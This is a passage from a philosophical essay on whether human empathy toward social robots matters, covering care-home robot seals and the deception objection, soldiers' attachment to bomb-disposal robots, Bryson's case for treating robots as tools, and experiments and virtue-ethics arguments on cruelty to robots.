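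Whether this gives empathy value beyond its usefulness depends on why companionship with a robot is worth having. If it is worth having only because it cheers people up, empathy is still a means, since it supports the companionship that cheers them up. Someone who thinks such companionship is good for its own sake needs to explain what is good about it when the robot feels nothing.

### The deception objection

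Turkle thought the exchange between the woman and Paro was deceitful. Robert Sparrow and Linda Sparrow made the objection in a 2006 paper on robots in aged care. *Are emotional robots deceptive?*, a later paper by Coeckelbergh, quotes their claim that people who feel happy with a robot usually do so because they mistakenly believe it has properties that it lacks. These "delusions", in their view, are what make people feel loved or cared for. The philosopher Eva Weber-Guskar (2021), in *How to feel about emotionalized artificial intelligence?*, summarises their conclusion about Paro. Put together, the argument looks like this:

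1. Paro benefits residents mainly because they believe that it has feelings, such as affection for them.
2. Paro has no feelings.
3. So a home that uses Paro to produce this benefit relies on deceiving its residents.
4. Deceiving people is morally wrong.
5. So it is wrong to use Paro in this way.

The claim that the benefit depends on a false belief is partly empirical, and there are reasons to doubt it. On Misselhorn's account, a resident can imagine that Paro is happy without believing it. She may also enjoy holding something soft or feeling the seal move when she strokes it, and neither requires a false belief. The scoping review *Effectiveness of digital technologies to engage and support the wellbeing of people* reports that people with milder cognitive impairment and less agitation gained more from Paro than those with more severe problems. They presumably also find it easier to remember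 that Paro is a machine, so if the benefit came mostly from delusion, we might have expected them to gain less. This evidence is only indirect, because people with severe dementia may gain less from most activities.

Still, some residents surely believe that the seal is alive or fond of them. The Sparrows worried about people who feel cared for when nobody cares. The case of the woman who consoled Paro adds to that worry, because a resident who believes she has comforted the seal is also wrong about what she has achieved.

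### Coeckelbergh's replies

In *Artificial companions*, Coeckelbergh sympathises with the intuition that there is something deceptive about mirrored vulnerability. But he thinks the assumptions behind the objection are hard to justify, for reasons to do with the concept of deception, the importance of appearance in social relations, and technologies that blur the line between the artificial and the natural.

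In *Are emotional robots deceptive?*, Coeckelbergh divides the charge of deception into three claims: that the robots intend to deceive, that their emotions are unreal, and that they pretend to be a kind of thing they are not. He treats the opposites of these claims as conditions that people take for granted when they communicate emotionally. He adapts this idea from Jürgen Habermas's theory that people who argue in good faith must assume certain ideal conditions, such as that only the better argument will count.

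Deception is usually understood as intending someone to believe something false. Coeckelbergh argues that intention requires consciousness, so current robots can't deceive anyone. This also means that people are morally responsible for any wrongdoing. Designers could intend to deceive, but he thinks they mostly want people to communicate naturally with the robot and don't wish to trick them.

This reply answers the charge that Paro lies, but it is weaker against the Sparrows, who speak of delusion. A home can foresee that a resident will take the seal for a living animal, rely on this for its effect, and never tell her otherwise. Whether we call that deception or something milder, she has a false belief about something that matters to her, and the home benefits from it. The objection still holds if we replace "relies on deceiving its residents" with "relies on residents' false beliefs".

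Coeckelbergh also argues that intentional deception is sometimes permissible. Nobody objects to showing small children films with talking rabbits, and most people, he says, accept some deception for the good of people with cognitive impairments. If so, the premise that deceiving people is wrong needs exceptions, and Paro may be one of them. This is a sensible point, but it justifies the deception rather than showing that there is none. Because the justification depends on the resident benefiting, the home has to make sure that she does. If a switched-off seal improves her mood about as much, the case for the more lifelike version is weaker.

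The reply about appearance starts from the fact that people have no direct access to one another's minds. With a friend, a pet or a robot, we go by appearance, and social life would be impossible if we kept asking whether the feelings they show were real. Coeckelbergh says that we have to assume others don't mean to deceive us, and that appearance is the only way to check.

We depend on appearances, but usually as evidence of what someone feels. Someone who learns that a friend faked affection to get an inheritance will feel cheated, even if the act was flawless and she enjoyed it. She relied on the appearance of affection because she wanted the affection. Perhaps not everyone wants affection from a robot. A resident who only wants a lively thing in her lap has lost nothing if it feels nothing. So the reply works for people who care about the appearance alone, and staff would have to find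 out whether a particular resident is one of them.

In discussing whether robot emotions are real, Coeckelbergh grants for the sake of argument that there is a strict line between the biological and the artificial, but asks why it should matter. People accept being moved by animated characters in films and games, so why should being moved by a robot be objectionable if they enjoy it? He also considers the idea that real emotions express an inner self, which robots lack, but points out that Buddhist and other Eastern traditions deny that humans have one either.

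Neither argument answers the most serious form of the worry. The Sparrows' objection doesn't depend on whether feelings come from cells or circuits. If engineers built a robot seal that was fond of its owner, she would be right to believe it was fond of her, but Paro isn't fond of anyone. Similarly, a Buddhist who denies that there is a self underlying experience doesn't deny that toothache hurts. Humans without an inner self could still have feelings, which Paro lacks.

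Coeckelbergh's conclusions are fairly cautious. In the 2010 article he says that people who want to keep the assumptions behind the objection need to answer the problems he raises convincingly, but he leaves open whether they could. In the later paper he proposes that emotional responses should be appropriate to their social context rather than authentic, and that people and robots would have to learn what is appropriate. He still advises designers who want people to trust their robots to avoid provoking the deception response for now. He also agrees with the Sparrows that using a robot to reduce human contact in a home is morally problematic.

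### Adults who know that it is a machine

In a care home it is often unclear what a resident believes about the seal. Weber-Guskar avoids this problem by considering healthy adults who choose an artificial partner and also have human relationships. Two of her examples involve a hologram and a chatbot, which have no robot body. In the third, Karen would like a pet but doesn't want to confine an animal to a small city flat, so she buys a Pleo, a robot dinosaur. She "feeds" it with electricity and tells friends about its funny behaviour. Karen knows how Pleo works, so any objection to her attachment can't be that someone deceived her about the robot.

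One could say that Karen deceives herself, because nobody could be attached to Pleo without believing that it has emotions. Weber-Guskar borrows Misselhorn's answer that Karen may only imagine the emotions, as people do with characters in films. But she points out that a film lasts two hours, while Karen lives with Pleo for years and it responds to what she does. Imagining emotions all day, she argues, is either impossible or hard to tell apart from self-delusion. She suggests that imagining them may be easier in a care home, where someone might use Paro for an hour a week.

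Short sessions do resemble a visit to the cinema, but some people with dementia may not keep track of what is pretence, as a cinema audience does. Weber-Guskar also thinks that happy self-delusion may be better than an unhappy life with the truth, and that it is less bad than deluding someone else. This defence doesn't apply in a home where other people bring the seal, introduce it and know what it is. Oliver Bendel, whose proposal she reports, wants robots made for personal relationships to remind their users from time to time that they are machines. Karen could hear such a reminder without being troubled by it, but a resident who has forgotten the last one might be disappointed every time.

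Weber-Guskar next considers whether a good relationship requires emotions on both sides. She argues that parents can have a good relationship with an infant who doesn't love them as they love it, and that people can be fond of a parakeet without knowing whether it is fond of them. These examples show that the two sides needn't feel the same thing, but not that one side can feel nothing, since infants feel a great deal and parakeets probably feel something.

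She answers that harder objection separately. She understands affection as valuing a particular individual, and not just for its usefulness. This doesn't require thinking that the individual can feel. Karen can't appropriately be glad that Pleo is happy, because it isn't, but she can be glad that it wags its tail when she comes in.

If this is right, the strategic argument doesn't apply to Karen's affection for Pleo, because she isn't fond of it in order to achieve something. But her affection also has less to do with empathy than one might expect, because Weber-Guskar has ruled out the robot's happiness as something Karen can appropriately respond to. Weber-Guskar defends something closer to delight in a particular thing and how it behaves. Someone who consoles Paro because they think it is sad still makes the mistake Weber-Guskar warns against.

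She also concedes that these relationships lack much of what people value in one another. Pleo has had no troubles of its own that could help it understand Karen's. It also can't leave her, so its staying doesn't show that it values her company. She says explicitly that such systems, as they exist now, are neither moral agents nor moral patients. In her view, people can have a good relationship with one without owing it anything.

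The last argument Weber-Guskar discusses is that affection for machines wastes time and emotional energy that people need. Robots can't flourish, so attention to them does them no good, whereas a lonely neighbour might benefit a great deal. She answers that Karen may spend her evenings with Pleo, because nobody has a moral right to another person's affection, and a rule about how people should distribute their affection would violate their autonomy.

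In a care home, the question is mostly about staff time, which residents do have a claim to. Inoue and colleagues introduce their trial with Japan's shortage of care workers, and they tested Paro with as little staff involvement as possible. If Paro occupies five residents for an hour, a carer could use that time to sit with a sixth, or a manager could conclude that the home needs one fewer carer.

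## Soldiers and bomb-disposal robots: empathy that gets in the way

Care-home staff may hope that residents will warm to a robot, but an army has no such hope for a robot it sends into a minefield, because the robot is there to take the blast in a person's place. In 2007 the journalist Joel Garreau wrote in The Washington Post about American soldiers and their robots. According to a commentary from Utrecht University, he saw the robots' deployment in Iraq and Afghanistan as "an unprecedented field study in human relationships with intelligent machines".

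In the Hidden Brain interview *Could You Kill A Robot*, Kate Darling, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, retells one of his scenes. The military was testing a robot shaped like a stick insect, which cleared mines by stepping on them. Each explosion blew off one of its six legs, and it walked on with the rest. The colonel in charge called off the test because he found it inhumane to watch the machine drag itself across the field.

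The robot was working as intended, and the colonel stopped the test only because of how he felt about the robot. If empathy toward robots is valuable only because it makes interactions with them succeed, he should have suppressed his empathy.

The bomb-disposal robots that soldiers work with aren't social robots in the sense used so far. Darling describes them as "sticks on wheels", and nobody designed them to show emotion, so any attachment to them forms without a designer's encouragement.

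### What bomb-disposal personnel reported

The colonel's story is a single anecdote. Carpenter (2013), in *The Quiet Professional*, offers more systematic evidence from interviews with 23 American military bomb-disposal personnel. She interviewed nine in person and 14 over Skype, for about an hour each, and found most of them through other participants.

All 23 defined a robot as a tool, a machine or a mechanical system. Many had named their own robots. A soldier whom Carpenter calls Brady named his robot Elly and coaxed her with "C'mon honey" while she pulled explosives apart. One team was sleeping in its truck five or six nights a week and called its robot Danielle so that the youngest man would "have a woman to cuddle with at night". After a bomb destroyed Danielle, the team voted on a name for the replacement.

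Some described a kind of mourning, usually mixed with jokes. Ben, an Air Force sergeant, spoke of "a sense of loss" when something happened to a robot, but said it was nowhere near what he would feel if a friend were wounded. After a bomb wrecked a robot a friend of his was operating, a sign appeared at their base with the friend's name and the words "Why did you kill me?" Jed, a Navy team leader, remembered being angry at losing a useful tool, a little melancholy, and glad that the bomb had hit the robot and not his team, and then added, "Poor little fella." Others felt no fondness. Aaron said that if his team felt anything toward their robots, it was anger and frustration, because the machines kept losing their radio link.

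Carpenter's participants also reported that danger to the robot did not affect their decisions. Brady said he would always send the robot before a person, and he didn't expect to miss any particular one. But after four months with a robot he was reluctant to replace it, more for convenience than out of sympathy, because he knew its quirks and didn't want to learn a new one's.

These are self-reports from people who take pride in keeping emotion out of their work, so they might not notice or admit that they had hesitated. Carpenter remains worried. She says in Armstrong's *Emotional attachment to robots could affect outcome on battlefield*, a university news report, that emotional attachment to something "will affect your decision-making". Her interviews neither confirm nor rule out that prediction.

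Some of what she recorded isn't empathy. One participant called the robot "an extension of my hands", and others said they could tell who was driving a robot by how it moved. Empathy is felt for someone or something else, so an operator who feels damage to the robot as damage to his own hand isn't empathising with it.

### The funeral at Taji

A more famous story about soldiers and robots has weaker support. In *Soldiers on Reddit talk about relationships with their robots*, Schroeder quotes an anonymous commenter who said that soldiers he had worked with lost a robot, awarded it a Purple Heart and a Bronze Star, and buried it with a 21-gun salute at Taji, a base near Baghdad. The Christian Science Monitor's *For a fallen robot, a 21-gun salute* repeats this story and separately mentions another commenter, who mourned a robot called Boomer.

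*Requiem for a War Robot* (González, 2022) identifies the robot in the grave at Taji as Boomer. It describes a bugle, 114-degree heat and medals dating from 2013, although the main American force had left Iraq at the end of 2011. Two anonymous stories seem to have merged and gained detail in the retelling.

Soldiers may well have held some funerals for robots. Carpenter told Armstrong that some of her participants mentioned one, and Armed Forces Journal's *Robots on the battlefield* (2007) reported that soldiers gave their robots names, honorary promotions and "Purple Hearts". But a mock medal can be a joke as well as a tribute, and we can't tell from these reports how the soldiers felt.

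Soldiers' reported feelings toward robots also include hostility. González quotes a Marine who said his team disliked an unreliable robot so much that they deliberately drove it over a bomb's pressure plate. His description of the robot's faults matches a Reddit comment in Schroeder's article almost word for word. If the story is true, hostility toward a robot can waste equipment just as sympathy can.

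### Is anything worth keeping?

The strategic argument leaves room for soldiers to have some forms of empathy with robots. Sarah, an Army specialist in Carpenter's study, described losing contact with her robot for a few seconds and then having to turn its cameras to work out where it was and which way it faced. Taking the robot's perspective in this modest, cognitive sense helps an operator do her job. Sympathy becomes a problem when concern for the robot makes someone reluctant to use it.

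Fondness for a robot can be useful. A soldier called Wade, who named his robot Fido, said he looked after it as well as he did his team members. He kept it clean and its batteries charged because if it failed, he would have to approach the bomb himself. Naming robots also kept up morale on long deployments. But these benefits give fondness only instrumental value, since a maintenance checklist could also keep the batteries charged and a pack of cards might do as much for morale.

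Darling thinks treating robots as living things is anything from "inefficient to dangerous" where people need them strictly as tools, but she also suggests a different reason for keeping this empathy. When her interviewer handed her a hammer and a robot dinosaur, she said that overriding the instinct to hesitate might do more harm than following it. An officer who can't bear to watch a machine limp may also be quick to notice when a person is suffering, and an army would lose something if it trained that sensitivity out of him. Whether training could remove one reaction and leave the other is an empirical question in the wider debate about cruelty and character.

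The colonel could also have felt sorry for the robot and let the test continue, much as a nurse can feel for a child and still give the injection. Jed seems to have managed something similar, since he pitied the robot and was still glad that it had gone in his place. So the case shows only that people must sometimes overrule their sympathy for a robot, not that they must get rid of it.

### Bryson's argument against building robots we owe something to

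The computer scientist Joanna Bryson would prefer that nobody had to overrule such feelings. Bryson (2010), in *Robots Should Be Slaves*, argues that people should build, sell and legally treat robots as servants. By "slaves" she means "servants you own", and she denies that robots are people. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People design and own robots and determine their goals, directly or indirectly.
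2. So a robot will mind damage or frustration only if someone builds it to.
3. People have limited time and attention for relationships, and what they spend on robots they can't spend on one another.
4. Treating robots as persons also lets people and institutions avoid responsibility that is really theirs.
5. So builders should make robots to which nobody owes anything, and owners should treat them as tools.

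The second step is that engineers could design a robot to detect rough handling, report it and even avoid the person responsible, without making it suffer. Bryson doubts that they could make a robot suffer, but her main point is that they don't need to.

She advises builders to back up a robot's memory elsewhere, mass-produce its body and avoid a human shape where they can, so that nobody has to hesitate over whether to save a person or a robot from a burning building. Bomb-disposal robots already come close to this. Brookings' *Robots at War* (2009) quotes the consolation that "when a robot dies, you don't have to write a letter to its mother". If the robots were also fully interchangeable, Brady would not have to relearn any quirks.

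Bryson's claim about limited attention is less strict than it sounds. She wants people to weigh the time they give a robot against how they would otherwise have spent that time and who would have benefited. She accepts that isolated people may gain from a bond with a machine, as some older people do from a bond with a dog. She also does not want to stop anyone from naming or petting a robot, as long as most people understand that it is a machine.

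Bryson's point about responsibility concerns robots as supposed moral agents. If an armed robot kills the wrong person, she holds its operators, its makers or the chain of command responsible, as they would be for any other tool. An army that blamed the robot would be excusing itself. This part of her argument would hold even if sympathy for robots took nothing away from other people.

Bryson develops the point about moral patients in a later paper, *Patiency Is Not a Virtue*. Societies make both their machines and their ethical systems, so she thinks nobody can settle whether an AI should be a moral patient just by examining it. People have to decide what to build and what to owe it, and she concludes that "we are therefore obliged not to build AI we are obliged to".

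Bryson's conclusion would be pointless if such an AI were impossible, so she leaves room for robots that are moral patients. Her argument doesn't address what happens if someone builds one anyway. The builder would have done wrong, but the robot might still have a claim to decent treatment, just as a child has claims on parents who should never have had children. Petersen, a philosopher who thinks people could create artificial persons with full moral standing, reports the view that giving such robots menial work would be a new form of slavery. Bryson's case for treating robots as tools works only for robots built as she specifies.

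### One-sided bonds

While Bryson worries mostly about wasted attention, Scheutz worries about exploitation in *The Inherent Dangers of Unidirectional Emotional Bonds between Humans and Social Robots*. A person can become attached to a robot that feels nothing in return, and someone else can then exploit that attachment. In his example, a hacker takes over a household robot and uses it to persuade its owner to buy certain products. A human friend might hold back out of guilt or empathy, which the robot wouldn't feel.

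This case is hypothetical, and the guilt ought to be the hacker's. But it shows a risk that Wade's affection for Fido hardly raises, because his team controlled the robot and shared his interest in staying alive. An owner whose robot takes instructions from a company has less protection from this risk.

Scheutz's remedy conflicts with Bryson's. He suggests giving robots ways of processing emotion that could be the basis for feelings about themselves and others. If this worked, the bond would no longer be one-sided. But the robot might be able to suffer, and its owner would have the obligations that Bryson wants builders to prevent.

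### Replies to Bryson

Some evidence supports the reply that people can't decide to feel nothing. Carpenter's participants all knew that their robots were tools, and some felt for them anyway. The students shown a robot hand under a knife also responded to it. Bryson can answer that people still control what they build and what they do about their feelings. But if machines this plain attract sympathy, better design can only reduce the problem, and knowing that a robot is a tool won't remove it.

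Others doubt that people have a fixed amount of concern, and that any they give to a robot must be taken from a person. Time is certainly limited, but an hour with a robot may replace an hour of television. Bryson's evidence is indirect. She cites the political scientist Robert Putnam on the decline of social ties in the twentieth century, and suggests that radio, television and computer games used up people's drive to socialise. She calls this explanation likely but doesn't test it, and it concerns entertainment more than empathy.

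The interviews show no obvious trade-off. Ben grieved far less for robots than he would have for a friend, and Wade looked after Fido partly to protect himself. But Carpenter did not measure whether soldiers with a favourite robot cared less about other people. González asks whether soldiers might humanise robots while dehumanising their enemies. As he notes, people dehumanised their enemies for centuries before they had robots, so even if both happened together, sympathy for robots wouldn't necessarily be the cause. There is also no good evidence here that caring about robots makes people care more about one another.

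A different objection concerns the word "slave". Loh and Loh, in *Social Robotics and the Good Life*, trace "robot" to a Czech word for forced labour and say that the idea of an artificial slave guided the development of robotics. The Conversation (2018) argues that the way people speak about AI helps reveal the decisions they are already making about its future. Bryson herself observes that cruelty is worst when people dehumanise those in their power and so stop empathising with them. Her critics can ask whether owners who get used to dehumanising a humanlike servant will confine that attitude to machines. The worry is reasonable, but it rests on history and analogy, not on studies of robot owners.

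Bryson could make her argument without the word. For people who dislike the idea of a servant, she also compares the robot to an extension of its owner's mind and abilities. Some bomb-disposal operators already talk about their robots in much the same way. The comparison suits a remote-controlled arm better than a robot that greets its owner at the door, which will probably seem like someone else whatever Bryson calls it.

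In *The Virtuous Servant Owner* (2021), Mois Navon looks for a middle course between treating social robots as mere machines and giving them a human-like status. Drawing on the ethics of the medieval Jewish philosopher Maimonides, he argues that owners may use a robot as a servant but should treat it considerately, for the sake of their own character. This would presumably allow a colonel to send a robot across a minefield, but give him a reason not to enjoy watching it being damaged.

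## People asked to smash a toy robot: does callousness toward robots harm character?

Navon wants owners to treat their robots considerately for the sake of their own character. This assumes that people who are callous toward robots do themselves some harm. Kate Darling has defended a similar idea since 2012, and once ran a workshop to see how people would react when told to hurt a robot.

Darling (2021), in *Could You Kill a Robot Dinosaur?*, describes how she and Hannes Gassert, one of the organisers of the Lift conference in Geneva, bought five Pleos, the type of robot dinosaur that other researchers had filmed being tortured. About 30 workshop participants split into five groups, and each group played with its Pleo, named it and dressed it up for a fashion contest. After 45 minutes, the workshop organisers told them to tie up the robots and go for coffee. When the participants came back,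 the organisers announced that the Pleos had tried to escape and needed a beating.

A few people tapped their robots softly on the back. One woman took out her robot's batteries and explained a little sheepishly that she was trying to spare it pain. The organisers then uncovered a knife, a hammer and a hatchet. Everyone refused to use them, though the organisers had expected some participants to say that it was only a robot. One woman agreed to hammer another group's Pleo to save her own, but stopped mid-swing and bent down to pet it. A man took the hatchet to his own group's Pleo only after the organisers threatened to destroy all the robots.

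Darling writes that the workshop "wasn't science". It had no comparison group, and participants could see what the others did. They had just spent 45 minutes personalizing the Pleos, and they might have balked at smashing an ordinary doll they had named and dressed. They giggled a lot, so some may have been playing along. In the discussion afterwards, most said it would be ridiculous to give robots legal protection from abuse. People can evidently be very reluctant to hurt a robot without thinking the law should protect it.

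### Frank and the mallet

Darling, Nandy and Breazeal later ran a controlled experiment at MIT, reported in *Empathic concern and the effect of stories in human-robot interaction* (2015), using the Hexbug Nano, a small toy robot that looks like an insect. They recruited 101 people through university mailing lists and didn't tell them beforehand what they would do. Each participant watched a Hexbug that either ran around or lay still. The experimenter then placed it on a board, where a hidden magnet held it in place, handed the participant a mallet and told them to strike the robot.

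Some participants first read a short text about the robot. In one version it was called Frank, was friendly but easily distracted, and liked the colour red. In another it was an "object" that had been around the lab for a few months, had recently got out of the building and behaved oddly ever since. The other participants read nothing. The researchers used video to time how long each person waited before striking, and counted a refusal as a wait one second longer than the longest recorded.

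On average, people waited 3.5 seconds if they had read nothing, 5.4 seconds if they had read about Frank and 6.1 seconds if they had read about the robot's past. Both differences were only just statistically significant (p < 0.045 and p < 0.047), and the researchers used one-tailed tests, which are easier to pass because they look for a difference in only one direction.

| Average wait before striking | Story | No story |
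| --- | --- | --- |
| Moving robot | 5.1 seconds | 4.4 seconds |
| Still robot | 6.5 seconds | 2.6 seconds |

The story made a clear difference only when the robot lay still. The researchers had also expected participants to hesitate longer over a moving robot, but overall they didn't. Some participants may have disliked insects, or the Hexbug's simple movements may have disappointed people who had just read about its personality.

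After the experiment, participants filled in a questionnaire on three of the tendencies measured in the needle study: concern for others, absorption in fiction and personal distress. Those who scored high on concern waited 6.4 seconds, compared with 3.6 seconds for those who scored low. The other two tendencies made no significant difference. Among people who had a still robot, those with more concern tended to wait longer if they had read a story (correlation 0.37), but not if they hadn't (−0.12).

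The link with concern matters because people might have hesitated for other reasons. A story could make the robot seem more valuable, or people could wonder why they had been given something to read. Neither explains why more concerned people waited longer. One participant reported sympathising with the robot because they, too, had been at the lab for a few months. But the scale measures compassion, so the finding is about sympathy more than empathy. People also rated themselves after striking the robot, and someone who had just hesitated might have felt more caring than usual. The researchers assume that this didn't affect the scores, because the questionnaire is meant to measure a lasting trait.

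Other experiments linked the response to different traits. Darling and colleagues note that people who reacted more strongly to the Pleo torture video tended to get more absorbed in fiction. In the study with needles and faces, brain activity correlated with personal distress. Darling and colleagues suggest that people may respond differently to a robot on a screen than to one on the table, but some of these links may also be chance findings from small samples.

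The experiment suggests that caring people are slower to hit a robot. The argument about character depends on a different claim, that hitting robots makes people less caring, and the experiment doesn't show whether this is true.

### From Kant's dog to the robot

The most famous version of that argument comes from Kant's lectures on ethics. In a passage that Schmetkamp quotes, a man shoots his dog because it can no longer work. Kant thinks the man violates no duty to the dog, because the dog cannot judge. But in his view the act is inhuman and damages the man's own humanity, which he ought to show other people. Kant adds that "he who is cruel to animals becomes hard also in his dealings with men".

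One charge is that the act itself is inhuman, and the other is a prediction about how the man will treat people. The first could be true even if the prediction is wrong.

In *Extending Legal Protection to Social Robots*, Darling (2012) considers limited legal protection for robotic companions, modelled on laws against animal abuse. In the 2016 version, which Schmetkamp quotes, she argues that people who treat animals inhumanely become inhumane themselves, and that this "logically extends" to robotic companions. Protecting the robots might keep people from becoming desensitised to living creatures.

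In a passage quoted in Robohub's *Robots giving rights to robots* (2013), Darling also suggests that if society protects animals because people are attached to them, it may want to protect social robots for the same reason. This argument would hold even if cruelty to robots had no effect on anyone's character. But it would protect only the robots that people are attached to, and it gives no reason to become attached to one.

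Whether Kant's argument extends to robots depends on why cruelty to a dog would harden anyone. Sparrow (2020), in *Virtue and vice in our relationships with robots*, gives one explanation. Animals in pain move and sound much like people in pain, so a man who learns to ignore an animal's pain may learn to ignore a person's. A whimpering Pleo could have the same effect. But perhaps cruelty hardens the man because he knows the dog is suffering and carries on anyway. In that case the argument doesn't extend to the Pleo, since a man who beats it knows it isn't suffering.

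### Misselhorn's version

In *Is Empathy with Robots Morally Relevant?* (2023), Misselhorn gives the argument a more exact form:

1. Robots that resemble humans or animals evoke empathy in people.
2. People who abuse such robots weaken their capacity for empathy.
3. That capacity is an important source of moral judgement, moral motivation and moral development.
4. So people should not abuse such robots, even if they owe the robots nothing.

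Misselhorn also concludes that designers should consider carefully where to use robots that evoke empathy and where to avoid them. On this view, a bomb-disposal robot with a baby's face would be a bad idea, because soldiers would have to override their empathy every time they sent it out.

The first premise is fairly secure. The argument requires only that the response to a robot draw on the same capacity people use with one another, even though it is disputed whether that response is really empathy. Misselhorn's theory of imagined perception implies that it does draw on this capacity, since someone who keeps beating a crying robot has to suppress a response to an imagined human being. With enough practice, he might get good at suppressing such responses. He doesn't have to believe that the robot suffers, so this is also a possible answer to the doubt about extending Kant's argument.

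But people can become insensitive to one thing without becoming insensitive to everything like it. A film editor who has cut the same death scene fifty times probably no longer flinches at it, but we would still expect a death in his family to move him. The second premise therefore needs evidence that insensitivity to robots leads to insensitivity to people.

Schmetkamp's main objection to the Kantian argument concerns the third premise. She says the argument treats empathy as if it included concern for others, and her example of the sadist shows that it need not. A man who enjoys making a robot scream may have excellent empathy. If he is a danger to people, it is because he doesn't care about them, and more empathy might only make him better at hurting them.

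Misselhorn could reply that she calls empathy an important source of morality, not a sufficient one. People who never grasp that others are in pain have little occasion to feel concern, so losing empathy would still be bad for them. That seems right, but then abusing robots could also harm people by weakening their concern while leaving their empathy intact. Evidence for the second premise would have to cover both empathy and concern. Darling and colleagues measured concern, but only as a trait participants already had when they arrived.

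Even if all three premises are true, they give people a reason not to abuse robots, but not a reason to empathise with them. Someone can use a robot as he uses a kettle, without abusing it or feeling anything for it. Schmetkamp points out that it isn't clear why a person who fails to empathise would become barbarous. Misselhorn's argument gives no reason to think he would, unless he has to suppress his empathy to use the robot like a kettle.

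### Does cruelty to robots carry over to people?

Sparrow gives the name "cruel habits" argument to the claim that people who abuse robots will treat people or animals worse. It depends on the assumption that how people treat a representation of something affects how they treat the thing itself. The long dispute over violent games and films is about the same assumption. In 2020 Sparrow described two camps in that dispute, each scornful of the other. One, which includes many social psychologists, thinks it obvious that violent media make people more violent. The other, which includes many scholars of games and culture, sees little or no evidence of this and stresses the lack of any effect on national rates of violent crime.

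National crime rates might not reveal a small effect, since many other things affect them. Sparrow suspects that representations have some influence, and notes that companies spend a lot on advertising because it works. But advertising encourages people to do things they have little reason not to do, such as buy a drink, and it is presumably harder to move someone to hit a person.

Games are also an imperfect guide to robots. Someone who attacks a Pleo swings a real hatchet at a thing that squirms, while a player presses a button. According to Sparrow, some robotics researchers argue that robots' bodies make them shape behaviour more than other media do. If so, robot abuse could be harmful even if violent games are not.

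Research on cruelty to animals is closer to Kant's case. Darling reports that many American states require vets, doctors and social workers to report animal abuse, and that a report triggers an investigation into child abuse, because the two often occur together. But this doesn't show that one causes the other, since cruelty to animals could just be a sign that someone is already violent. She says the research is mixed and experts are divided on whether children who abuse animals become more violent.

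Studies of robot abusers would face the same problem. People with less concern for others hit the Hexbug sooner. If they also abuse robots more often, robot abusers will on average treat people worse than others do, even if abusing robots doesn't change how anyone treats people. To find out whether it does, researchers would have to assign people at random to treat a robot roughly or gently for some months, and then observe how they treat other people.

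Cappuccio, Peeters and McDonald (2019), in *Sympathy for Dolores*, acknowledged that systematic long-term experiments on human–robot interaction were still lacking. *Social Robots as Social Proxies for Fostering Connection and Empathy Towards Humanity* (2025), a study that placed robots in people's homes, examines whether a robot that shares other people's stories can make its users feel more empathy for those people. Such a robot might well succeed, but because of the stories. Its success wouldn't show whether people who are gentle with the robot become gentler with one another, or whether people who kick it become more callous.

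Parents have raised a milder version of the worry about voice assistants. Darling reports that some complained that the assistants teach children to bark commands, and that Google and Amazon responded with optional features that encourage children to say the "magic word". The complaints aren't evidence that the children became ruder to people.

Mistreating robots could also make people less cruel. Darling once told Charlie Brooker, creator of the television series *Black Mirror*, that nobody knows whether violence toward lifelike robots is a healthy outlet or, as Brooker finished her sentence, "just trains people's cruelty muscles". Sparrow points out that people who defend robot abuse as an outlet are also making a causal claim, so they need evidence as much as Kant's followers do.

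Without good evidence either way, whether a precaution is worth taking depends on how much it would restrict people. Darling says she would stop her child from kicking a robot dog in the park, partly because it is someone else's property and partly so that the child doesn't learn that it is fine to kick living things. That is sensible, because a child loses almost nothing by not kicking robots. Punishing adults for what they do to their own robots at home would interfere much more with their lives and would need a stronger case.

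### Cruelty as a vice in itself

Sparrow thinks the dispute over carry-over is so entrenched that critics of robot abuse should look for an argument that avoids it. He finds one in virtue ethics, which judges actions by the character they express. In one of his examples, a man is polite to his white robot butler but swears at his black one and sometimes beats it. Sparrow suspects that many people will find this racist and wrong, even without knowing how the man treats his colleagues.

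Cruelty works the same way on this account. Character consists partly of what a person feels and fantasises about, and Sparrow holds that only a cruel person would take pleasure in "torturing" a robot. He therefore considers the act vicious even if the person never hurts another person or an animal. His argument develops Kant's first charge but leaves out the prediction.

The virtue version judges people by their motives, so it treats some cases differently from the causal version. The man who took the hatchet to his group's Pleo did it to save the others, which was hardly cruel. Cappuccio and colleagues also don't blame a worker for refusing to empathise with robots when the job is to dismantle old ones or kick new ones to test their balance. But if getting used to a robot's apparent distress makes people callous, that worker is at more risk than a sadist who mistreats a robot once.

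It can be hard to tell what someone is enjoying. Darling describes a short-lived internet fad for setting fire to Tickle Me Elmo, a motorised doll that kept laughing as it burned. Viewers who laughed may have enjoyed the idea of someone burning to death, or they may have found the doll's continued giggling absurd. Only the first reaction looks cruel. Sparrow goes further and says that enjoying representations of unethical behaviour is itself unethical. Taken literally, this would condemn anyone who enjoys watching a good villain. He would do better to distinguish enjoying the performance from enjoying the suffering, which would also excuse some people who are rough with robots.

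### Is kindness to a robot a virtue?

Sparrow denies that kindness to a robot is a virtue, even if cruelty to one is a vice. He imagines someone who pats a robot dog every day, gives it treats and speaks to it gently, and he finds nothing admirable in this behavior.

He defends this asymmetry partly by comparing failed attempts. We judge attempted murder to be nearly as bad as murder, but we don't think a failed attempt to help is nearly as good as helping, especially if it never had a chance of success. Being kind to a robot dog is an attempt of this sort, because the dog can't benefit.

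His stronger reason involves practical wisdom, Aristotle's term for knowing what is good and understanding the world well enough to act on it. According to Aristotle, nobody can have the other virtues without it. A wise person knows that robots feel nothing and directs her kindness to creatures that can benefit from it, but a person can be cruel without such wisdom.

Sparrow allows exceptions. Someone who winces when a robot dog is kicked may be showing concern for real dogs, which is evidence of a kind disposition. Someone who reasonably mistakes a robot for an animal may also show real kindness toward it. The woman who consoled Paro could qualify if she reasonably mistook it for a real seal.

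The asymmetry rests on intuitions that Sparrow says he hasn't formally tested, although audiences at his talks seemed to share them. A person's reason for being kind to the robot also matters. Suppose a girl carefully puts her Pleo to bed to practise for the puppy she will get next year. She knows the Pleo feels nothing, so she isn't deluded, and her practice seems to deserve some credit. Sparrow could agree that the practice is useful. He accepts that if behaviour toward robots carries over to people and animals, there is a case for designing robots that encourage kindness. But the kindness would then be valuable as training, and whether such training works is again an empirical question.

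### Robots that obey

Cappuccio and colleagues think that treating robots considerately can be virtuous. Citing Blay Whitby, they start from the worry that without clear rules, people might treat robots in ways nobody would accept toward humans or animals. They argue that robots have no rights but still deserve moral consideration, because people cultivate virtues and vices in their relationships with robots.

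To explain why the same isn't true of cars, they draw on social recognition theory, which holds that people's sense of who they are depends partly on how others acknowledge them. A social robot seems to recognise its owner as a person, and the owner responds to it as someone who can. People don't respond to cars this way, so shouting at a car is less likely to become a way of relating to others.

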